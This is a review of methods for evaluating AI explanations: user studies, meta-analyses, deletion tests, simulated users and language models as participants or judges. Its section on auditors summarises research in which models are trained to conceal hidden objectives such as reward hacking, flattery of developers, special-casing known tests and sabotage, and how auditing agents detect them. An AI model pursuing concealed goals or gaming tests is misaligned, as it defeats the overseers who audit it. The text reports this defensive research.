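Code review suits these experiments because engineers routinely decide whether to accept a proposed change. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review (2026)*, 34 people took part in an online experiment that varied the amount of explanation given by an AI reviewer. More explanation increased their trust in the reviewer, but they followed its recommendations most often when given a moderate amount. They took about the same time to decide in each condition.

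The experiment did not test whether explanations help engineers notice a wrong recommendation. The researchers say that to test this, they would have to pair each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations, and recruit more people. Until someone runs that test, the increase in trust is not a reason to require fuller explanations.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings (2026)* describes a more gradual approach to developing a tool that explains security warnings in code. The researchers first ran a user study of a prototype, then held a workshop with people from industry to learn how the explanations would need to work in professional use. They based the requirements for the next version on both. This seems sensible for a small team, because a short trial may miss problems that engineers would recognise immediately from their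 own work.

### Auditors looking for hidden behaviour

The auditor of the hiring model knows roughly what to look for, because discrimination is already a legal concern. Other auditors have to find out whether anything is wrong with a model at all. Researchers test methods for this in auditing games, where one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams of people with different kinds of access then investigated the model. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

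This is direct evidence that human experts can sometimes discover a concealed objective. It supports giving such auditors enough access to investigate, but it can't show which kind of access or explanation they need. Teams differ in skill as well as access, and three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The researchers also couldn't have a team try again with a different tool, because the team would already know the answer.

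AI agents can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential. But agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that people wouldn't, so Anthropic warns against assuming that the same tools would help human auditors.

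Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Their agent could chat with each model, usually had one additional tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue, and did not examine the audited model's internals.

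Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training in concealment, but lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models that had received the stronger training. Marks and colleagues had also trained their model on such documents, which may be one reason internal tools were so useful in that game.

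Sometimes a tool found relevant information that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. A tool listed internal features related to input and output formats in programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Besides being relevant, an explanation for auditors should therefore suggest a specific hypothesis that they can check.

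All of these models had artificial faults. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would affect a model's behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

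One of the tools was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and whatever the change affected, but rarely connected them. They included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the prediction task is not useful in itself, because an auditor could make the change and rerun the model. But an auditor who wants to know why a model penalises employment gaps needs the causal connection, and the agent mostly had to guess it when using these tools.

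The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that current tools give automated auditors no clear gains, but it relies on this same experiment, so it isn't further evidence. Better tools may change the result. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved scores on several auditing tasks by using information from more parts of the model and reducing false claims. They also found that longer training could make the autoencoders worse at some of these tasks.

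Real audits may combine people and agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that one person working with an automated agent identified three models that would sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. This supports using such a team to screen for open sabotage. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and five models are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

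Most of the newer evidence on tools therefore concerns automated auditors. Tests with agents closely resemble the real job if a company has agents do its audits. A company that employs human auditors can use the tests to find promising tools before asking its few auditors to try them. Results with people could differ, because a human auditor might notice the clue about programming competitions that the agent missed, or might give up on a tool whose output takes hours to read.

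### What realistic experiments cost

Three analysts took part in the fraud experiments because the company had only three. They fitted the experiments around their normal duties, which Chen and Talwalkar describe as a logistical challenge. With so few people, the researchers had to randomly assign purchases, rather than analysts, to the conditions. They could then compare explanations, but they couldn't tell whether less experienced analysts would benefit more. Jabbour and colleagues reached far more professionals by using written cases, but their survey still took from April 2022 to January 2023, according to The Hospitalist.

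The outcome of a real case isn't always known. The retailer had fraud labels for past purchases, but no record of how many honest customers paid another way after being declined. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that half did. If all of them did, a wrongly declined purchase of $100 would cost $30 instead of $80, and a cautious analyst would look better. Audits can avoid this problem by using planted faults, but these may be easier to find than natural ones.

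Even a realistic experiment differs from ordinary work. One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. Some analysts checked the explanations more carefully than they probably would at work, which may have contributed to their slower reviews. At work, analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes, so over several months they might learn which explanations to use and which to ignore.

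The results also come from one workplace at one time. The analysts said that managers change their priorities with the client and the season, so an explanation that adds fifteen seconds per purchase may be acceptable in an ordinary week but not on Black Friday.

The hiring company would also need a large number of CVs if its screener rarely made mistakes. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty, and managers catch 60% of these mistakes. By the same calculation as for the rejection letters, the company would need about 353 wrongful rejections with the explanation and 353 without it to detect an improvement to 70%. It would therefore need at least 17,650 CVs in each condition, which would take a manager who reads eighty a day about 220 working days.

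The company could save time by adding CVs that the screener is known to have misjudged. If the screener had misjudged one in ten of the CVs, a manager would need only about 44 days per condition. But frequent mistakes would probably make the manager more alert, as in the simplified experiments. The company can adjust the averages to the real error rate afterwards, but it can't correct for this extra alertness.

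## Reviews and meta-analyses of studies with people

The hiring company could skip its own experiment if other researchers had already tested similar explanations on similar people. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question that meet stated rules, and a meta-analysis combines their results into an average. Both are more useful when many studies exist and researchers ran them well.

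### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of academic literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some kind of study with people.

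The true share is probably several times higher. A paper was among the 253 only if it used a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms didn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%.

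They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five papers evaluated explanations with users, and one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence. The share with user evaluations is much higher in this survey partly because its sample is narrower. A search for any mention of explainable AI probably also finds many papers that just apply a standard method to a new prediction problem and have no new explanation to test.

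A separate survey, also titled *Position* (2026), covered 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what explanations should achieve.

### The quality of the studies

Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also poorly represent real users and applications.

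For *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found 235 articles on experiments that measured how well people did a task with one of the main types of explanation. At least 82 of them, more than a third, had no control group that worked without explanations. After Haag removed these and others that didn't fit the analysis, 27 articles remained.

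Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could affect the later results. This is reasonable, but it rules out designs like that of the fraud experiments, and so probably some of the most realistic studies.

Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the studies recruited students to test tools meant for people such as doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Many of the tests were also too easy to pass. Some asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as a text with grammatical errors.

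The researchers who test an explanation method often invented it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, heatmaps that show which parts of an input most affected the output. About half of the publications mainly presented a technical innovation and added a user study. This gives the researchers a reason to hope for a good score, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

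Even sound studies can be hard to combine. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) found that researchers had measured 30 different qualities across 73 papers. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis needs a common unit, because one experiment may report the percentage of correct answers and another the average error in dollars. The usual unit is Hedges' *g*:

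*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If managers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means an improvement of about 5 points.

Haag's meta-analysis covers experiments in which people chose between set answers, such as "genuine" and "fake". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered a wider range of tasks in 106 experiments, many of them without explanations. Their main results were:

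| Meta-analysis | What people worked with | Compared with | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI advice and explanations | No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI advice and explanations | AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | AI, with or without explanations | No AI | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | AI, with or without explanations | The person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

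The first row comes from 4,589 participants and the second from 7,706.

These seemingly contradictory results come from different comparisons. Suppose managers judge 75% of CVs correctly on their own, 82% with the screener's verdict, and 83% with the verdict and an explanation, while the screener alone judges 85% correctly. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, managers with explanations score 0.8 standard deviations higher than managers without AI, 0.1 higher than managers with the verdict alone, and 0.2 lower than the screener alone.

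Only the second row isolates the effect of adding explanations. Most of the 0.52 gain seems to come from the AI's advice, so it would be misleading for a vendor to cite that figure as evidence for its explanations.

### How solid is the small gain?

The gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely it was that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were that researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups, or had removed participants after assigning them. The pooled effects of adding explanations to AI advice were:

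| Risk of bias | Pooled effect |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The differences between these categories were statistically significant. In the studies at low risk, the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so the true average could be zero. Without the studies at high risk, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

An effect this small is also hard to detect in one experiment. By the usual standards, a company would need about 1,940 people in each group to detect a *g* of 0.09. A smaller experiment that found no significant difference would be weak evidence against such a gain.

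Haag also compared types of explanation with AI advice alone. Feature attributions had a pooled effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The types did not differ significantly, and the wide interval for counterfactuals is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The company therefore can't use these figures to choose between its two rejection letters. The figures also describe people who make decisions with an AI's help, whereas the bookkeeper receives a decision.

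### When should a person be involved at all?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 on average when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same design for several tasks:

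| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on average when people chose between set options, and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, although this gain was not statistically significant.

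Neither the presence of AI explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations. This seems premature for work on requirements, because they compared experiments with explanations to other experiments without them. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, this could hide a benefit. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which is a better test, and found a small benefit.

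The finding about participants has the same weakness. Doctors usually took part in medical experiments and crowdworkers in other experiments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the participant from the effect of the task.

### What an average near zero can hide

An average near zero could mean that explanations do almost nothing for anyone. It could also mean that they help some people and harm others. Suppose an explanation raises experienced recruiters' accuracy by 6 points and lowers new recruiters' accuracy by 4. If 40% of the participants are experienced, the average effect is

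0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0

A company where 80% of recruiters are experienced would gain 4 points from the same explanation, and more if it showed the explanation only to the experienced ones.

Some evidence suggests that explanations affect groups of users differently. In an experiment on detecting disinformation, written explanations improved the performance of crowdworkers but not of journalists. However, the experiment included 406 crowdworkers and only 27 journalists, so it could easily have missed a benefit for the journalists. The explanations could also lead crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

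*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many contradictory results come from differences in what participants know. This remains a hypothesis because most studies don't report participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis in enough detail to compare them. Haag could not test whether knowledge of AI changes the effect of explanations because too few studies had measured that knowledge.

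The spread of results in Haag's analysis gives a rough idea of how often explanations do harm. If all 68 estimates were equally precise and the true effects followed a bell curve, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and explanations would lower performance in about a third of settings. But much of this spread comes from five unusual estimates. Without them, the average is 0.10, the standard deviation falls to about 0.09, and explanations would lower performance in about one setting in seven. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate, because the five estimates could be flukes or could come from the settings where explanations matter most. Both figures are based on group averages, so they can't show whether explanations helped some people in a group and hindered others.

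The conditions in which people use an AI system may matter as much as who those people are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback.

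When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. A plausible reason is that people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

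The evidence for this is still weak. The positive result comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback of this kind is scarce in hiring, because the company rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done. The company could instead have the manager practise on CVs where someone has already checked the screener's verdict against the screening rules, and tell him after each one whether the verdict was right. It should test whether this helps before requiring it for every manager.

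### Requirements for particular groups

Given the meta-analyses, the company shouldn't assume that an explanation will improve the hiring manager's decisions. It should compare the decisions he makes with an explanation to those he makes with the screener's verdict alone. If the company wants explanations for another reason, such as meeting a legal duty, the small average gain isn't a reason to leave them out.

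The pooled results contain almost nothing about the other people in the hiring example. Haag excluded explanations that help developers diagnose a model, and experiments in which people predict what a model will do. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone. An auditor looking for the cause of a bias and an applicant preparing an appeal have different tasks. Explanations may still help them, but the company would learn more about explanations for applicants from a single good experiment with rejection letters than from these pooled results.

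A requirement also has to specify the outcome an explanation should achieve. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers and found that explanations improved how well people thought they understood a model, but had mixed effects on measured understanding and trust. Explanations also did not make systems seem fairer. A requirement that applicants feel they understand their rejection would therefore probably be easier to meet than a requirement that they can judge whether to appeal.

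Haag's analysis also leaves out the time people took, their mental effort and any long-term learning, so an explanation that only saved the manager time would appear useless.

### Repeating experiments with other people

Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, recalls that when the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology experiments, only 36% of the results replicated. Researchers had often been able to keep trying different analyses of their data until something looked significant. Psychologists now commonly preregister their experiments and share their materials and data. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for similar changes in research on explanations, including standard reporting guidelines and shared study materials.

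Replications are still rare in explainable AI. Some researchers repeat their own experiments, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their experiment on predicting apartment prices, but repeating an experiment with a different group of users is much less common.

One of the few series of replications concerns group recommender systems, which might choose a restaurant for five friends with different tastes and explain the choice. This work has drawn attention to several choices in study design: the baseline, the complexity of the task, whether each participant sees one version or several, and whether participants judge the recommendation as members of the group or as outsiders. A friend who hates fish may find the explanation for a seafood restaurant less convincing than an outsider would. If a replication changes several of these at once and gets a different result, researchers can't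 tell which change was responsible, as happened with the second fraud experiment.

To find out whether results from job seekers apply to recruiters, researchers could give both groups the same CVs, verdicts and explanations in one experiment. This takes many more people than testing one group. For example, an explanation might raise job seekers' accuracy from 60% to 70% but leave recruiters at 60%. If each person judged one CV, researchers would need about 730 people in each of four groups, including 1,460 recruiters, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the effects differ. If each person judged ten CVs, and the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, they would need about 280 recruiters. Few companies employ that many, but several companies could run the experiment together.

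## Automatic metrics and simulated users as substitutes for people

To test twenty versions of a rejection letter, a company would need more than a thousand job seekers, while a computer can score all twenty in an afternoon. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists other drawbacks of tests with people. Different participants give different results, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and some tests need knowledge that participants lack. For example, when rating explanations of how a model recognised a bullmastiff, people who know little about dogs may give a high score to one that highlights features all dogs share.

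Testing explanations on people can be cheap. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested explanation methods on online participants for about $50 per method and task. Substitutes are more attractive when the explanations have few intended users, like the retailer's three fraud analysts, or when there are too many versions to test on people.

### A deletion test by hand

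The best-known formal metric of faithfulness is the deletion test. The tester removes the input that the explanation ranks as most important, runs the model again, removes the next input, and so on. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score for its original answer should fall quickly.

Suppose the screener fails any applicant whose rejection score is above 80, and calculates the score as

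2 × (months of employment gap) + (requested salary in thousands of dollars) + 5 × (typing errors)

The bookkeeper has an 18-month gap, asks for a $50,000 salary and made two typing errors, so she scores 36 + 50 + 10 = 96. Explanation A ranks the gap first, then the errors, then the salary. Explanation B ranks the salary first, then the gap, then the errors.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to put another value in its place. One option is zero. Another is the value for an average applicant, say a gap of 4 months, a salary of $48,000 and one error. The rejection scores are then:

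| | After one deletion | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, zeros | 60 | 50 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Explanation B, zeros | 46 | 10 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Explanation A, average applicant | 68 | 63 | 61 | 64.0 |
| Explanation B, average applicant | 94 | 66 | 61 | 73.7 |

A lower average counts as more faithful. B is rated more faithful with zeros and A with the average applicant, although the model and the explanations are the same in both cases.

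Replacing inputs with zeros shows what makes up her score, while replacing them with the average applicant's values shows what sets her apart from other people. In van Fraassen's terms, the replacement value works as a contrast class. The bookkeeper probably wants to know why she failed when others passed, so A suits her better. Colin and colleagues point out that a deletion test favours explanation methods that use the same replacement value internally. Here, a method that compares each input with zero would produce B and do better on the test that uses zeros, while one that compares it with the average applicant would produce A and do better on the test that uses the average.

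Replacing values with zeros can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with a requested salary of zero, and the output may change only because the input is unusual. A test called ROAR addresses this by retraining the model after each deletion, but its results describe the retrained models, not the original. If the company deleted the employment gap, a retrained screener might infer it from the dates of each job and reject the same people. The gap would look unimportant even though the original screener relied on it.

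### Deletion scores and what people can do

Colin and colleagues compared six methods for making heatmaps, with 1,150 participants in total. There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Participants studied images together with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided their accuracy by that of people who had studied without heatmaps, so a score of 1 means no benefit. Some of the results were:

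| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Placebo (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Deletion scores did not predict which heatmaps would help people. In the first two tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. Two other faithfulness metrics were no better at predicting usefulness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets the results for the first two tasks as a negative correlation.

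The data are too limited to support that interpretation. With six methods per task, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that a good deletion score does not guarantee a useful heatmap.

No heatmap helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier uses their length, shape or colour.

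The deletion test may still be a good measure of faithfulness even if its scores correlate poorly with usefulness. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that researchers often conflate faithfulness with usefulness.

### Explanations that people wrote or marked

Other metrics compare an explanation with one from a person. In image research, the person usually draws a box around the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the most intense point of a heatmap falls inside the box, and similar metrics measure how much the heatmap and the box overlap.

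Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether these scores predict how well people do. They had 320 people judge whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Half judged pictures of various objects and animals, and half judged pictures of dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures.

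For Grad-CAM heatmaps on the general pictures, the correlation between a heatmap's score and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, depending on the metric, so the score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the dog pictures, and for a second heatmap method on both sets, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These figures may understate the connection, because as few as two people judged each picture with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for a single picture is very noisy. The comparison also left out pictures the classifier labelled wrongly, since the boxes mark the true object, so it can't show whether the metrics predict which heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

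The hand-drawn boxes themselves are also a problem, because a heatmap could match one very well without containing any information about the classifier. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. On the general pictures, they were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

Researchers make similar comparisons with text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes a case where researchers preferred one method because it marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in "used to be my favorite". People read the phrase that way, but the model may have relied only on "favorite". *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias.

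Suppose a recruiter marks the employment gap and the missing payroll certificate as reasons to reject the bookkeeper, but the screener actually rejected her because of her first name. An explanation citing the gap and the certificate would match the recruiter's perfectly, while a faithful explanation, citing only her first name, would score zero for agreement. Agreement with a person's explanation therefore measures plausibility, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers to stop using plausibility as their only measure.

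There is also a problem with treating human explanations as a single kind of thing. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, divides those in language research into three types:

- **Evidence** is the part of a text that supports an answer, without any account of how it does so.
- **A proximal mechanism** says how the text leads to the answer, though it always leaves out some steps.
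- **A procedure** is a rule to follow, such as checking whether "and his wife" comes between two names to find out whether the people are married.

Even within one type, people's answers depend on what they are asked. In one study of film reviews, participants had to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. In another, participants had to highlight all the words that reflected the reviewer's opinion. Software that highlights three words could score well against the first set of answers and badly against the second.

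People may also be unable to give a valid explanation. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. Tan also cites research in which people making admission decisions used legitimate information to justify preferences that were based on race. If recruiters do the same, a company that treats their notes as correct explanations would reward its screener for reproducing those false justifications.

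Tan separates tasks where people know the right answer from tasks where a model may find patterns that people don't recognise. Recruiters can check whether a CV mentions a required certificate, so they can mark the relevant line reliably. They are less able to predict who will do the job well, so their explanations of those predictions deserve less trust.

### Training a program to use the explanation

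Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a method called SimEvals, which replaces the participant with a small machine-learning model, the agent. It has three steps:

1. Generate many examples of what a participant would see, such as an input with its explanation, and label each with the correct answer to the participant's question.
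2. Train the agent on some of these examples.
3. Test it on the others.

The researchers repeat this for each type of explanation. If the agent does much better with one type than with the others, that type contains more of the information the task requires.

They checked the results against online participants, with 20 people for each type of explanation. In one task, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose. In the other, it was whether someone had filled in missing values in the training data with an average, which can bias the model. A GAM, one of the explanations, is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The share of correct answers was:

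| | Would the output rise? Agent | Would the output rise? People | Faulty data? Agent | Faulty data? People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the agent picked out the explanations that helped people most. LIME was by far the best in the first task but much worse than SHAP and GAM in the second, so a ranking for one task would have been misleading for the other. The agent also reproduced the order in Hase and Bansal's experiment on predicting a model's output, where LIME came first, Anchor second and no explanation last. But people's results with LIME and Anchor in that experiment were too close to establish which was better.

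People did much worse than the agent, partly because the agent can train on a thousand examples without getting tired. In the first task, people with SHAP did slightly worse than guessing, possibly because some wrongly assumed that a positive SHAP score means that raising the feature will raise the output. SimEvals can detect that an explanation lacks information, but they may miss that it misleads people, because an agent learns in training to disregard misleading signals.

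It can also undervalue explanations that work by drawing attention to something, such as a highlighted line in a CV, because an agent that already processes the whole CV would gain little from them. Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, and warn that small differences between the agents' scores may not hold for people.

### Language models as participants

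A language model can take part in an experiment without special training, because researchers can give it the same instructions as a person. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat an experiment on causal and counterfactual explanations. The original participants had rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted an app's answers, and said how confident they were. Some cases concerned the alcohol limit for driving and others the safety of unfamiliar chemicals.

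The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They did best on the predictions and worst on confidence. If each result had two equally likely outcomes, coin tosses would match at least six about a quarter of the time. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models, most of them newer, versions of five published experiments. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The averages across models were:

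| Experiment | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Which explanations make people want to see a film | 0.76 |
| Which explanations teach people to predict new cases | 0.71 |
| Which explanations help people use AI advice | 0.67 |
| Which explanations help health professionals improve a model | 0.57 |
| Which changes people would make after a loan rejection | 0.51 |
| All five | 0.65 |

The middle three experiments compared only three conditions each, so a model that swaps two neighbours in the ranking still gets a correlation of 0.5, and a random ranking would do at least that well half the time. Nine of the 14 models got exactly 0.5 in the experiment on AI advice. Models that did well in one experiment also didn't always do well in another. For example, Claude 4.8 Opus ranked the conditions perfectly for teaching and AI advice but scored −0.5 for improving a model.

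Kenny and colleagues left a second advice experiment, on classifying short biographies, out of their main results because the models did so well without help that the explanations could make little difference. A company could have the same problem if it used a language model to play a hiring manager, because the model might find things in the CV that a hurried manager would miss.

A model doesn't have to match people's scores to rank two explanations correctly. Let *μᵢ* and *μⱼ* be people's average scores with two explanations, and let *εᵢ* and *εⱼ* be the amounts by which the model's scores are too high. The order is certain to survive if

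|*εᵢ* − *εⱼ*| < |*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*|

In the teaching experiment, people got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations and 59.0% right without explanations. If a model scored 20 points higher than people in both conditions, its score would still be higher with counterfactuals. If it scored 16 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 22 points higher without explanations, its scores would be 79.6% and 81.0%, and the order would reverse.

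Checking this condition requires knowing how people score. The ranking is most reliable when the explanations differ a lot, but in Haag's meta-analysis, adding explanations to AI advice produced a gain of only 0.09 standard deviations. A language model is therefore least reliable for close comparisons, which are also the ones that a company would need the most people to settle. Collecting more answers from the model doesn't solve this, because it makes the ranking more stable but not necessarily more accurate. About 100 answers were enough to make most of the rankings stable.

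Knowing the order may also not be enough. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models reproduced the direction, but not the size, of effects on people. If a company wants to know whether a clearer letter would help ten more applicants in every hundred or only one, it still has to test the letter with applicants.

### Language models as judges

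A model acting as a judge rates explanations instead of using them. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities while playing the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. In a separate survey, 48 people rated some explanations of a prediction that a customer would leave a phone company. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of four explanations on each quality, and the resulting 32 pairs of human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.69.

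Much of this agreement could come from differences between the qualities. GPT-5.4 rated explanations 5.7 on average for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. A judge could match people's ratings quite well just by scoring every explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, even if it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. To choose between letters, a company needs a judge that agrees with people within each quality. The correlations within qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the model nearly reversed people's ranking. With only four explanations, none of these correlations is reliable.

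The faithfulness ratings have a more basic problem because GPT-5.4 could not run the models being explained. Its ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (−0.13) and depended mainly on which method had produced the explanation. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation.

Other studies have had different results on which qualities a language model can judge. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a model's ratings of conciseness had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which used 24 explanations of software failures and 12 people, found that the model and people agreed least on brevity and well on causes and next steps. A company therefore can't assume that a model that judges one kind of explanation well will do the same for rejection letters.

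Two judges may also agree with each other but not with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.86, but no judge's ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study. Specialist subjects seem difficult too. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 documents from human rights cases and found at most fair agreement.

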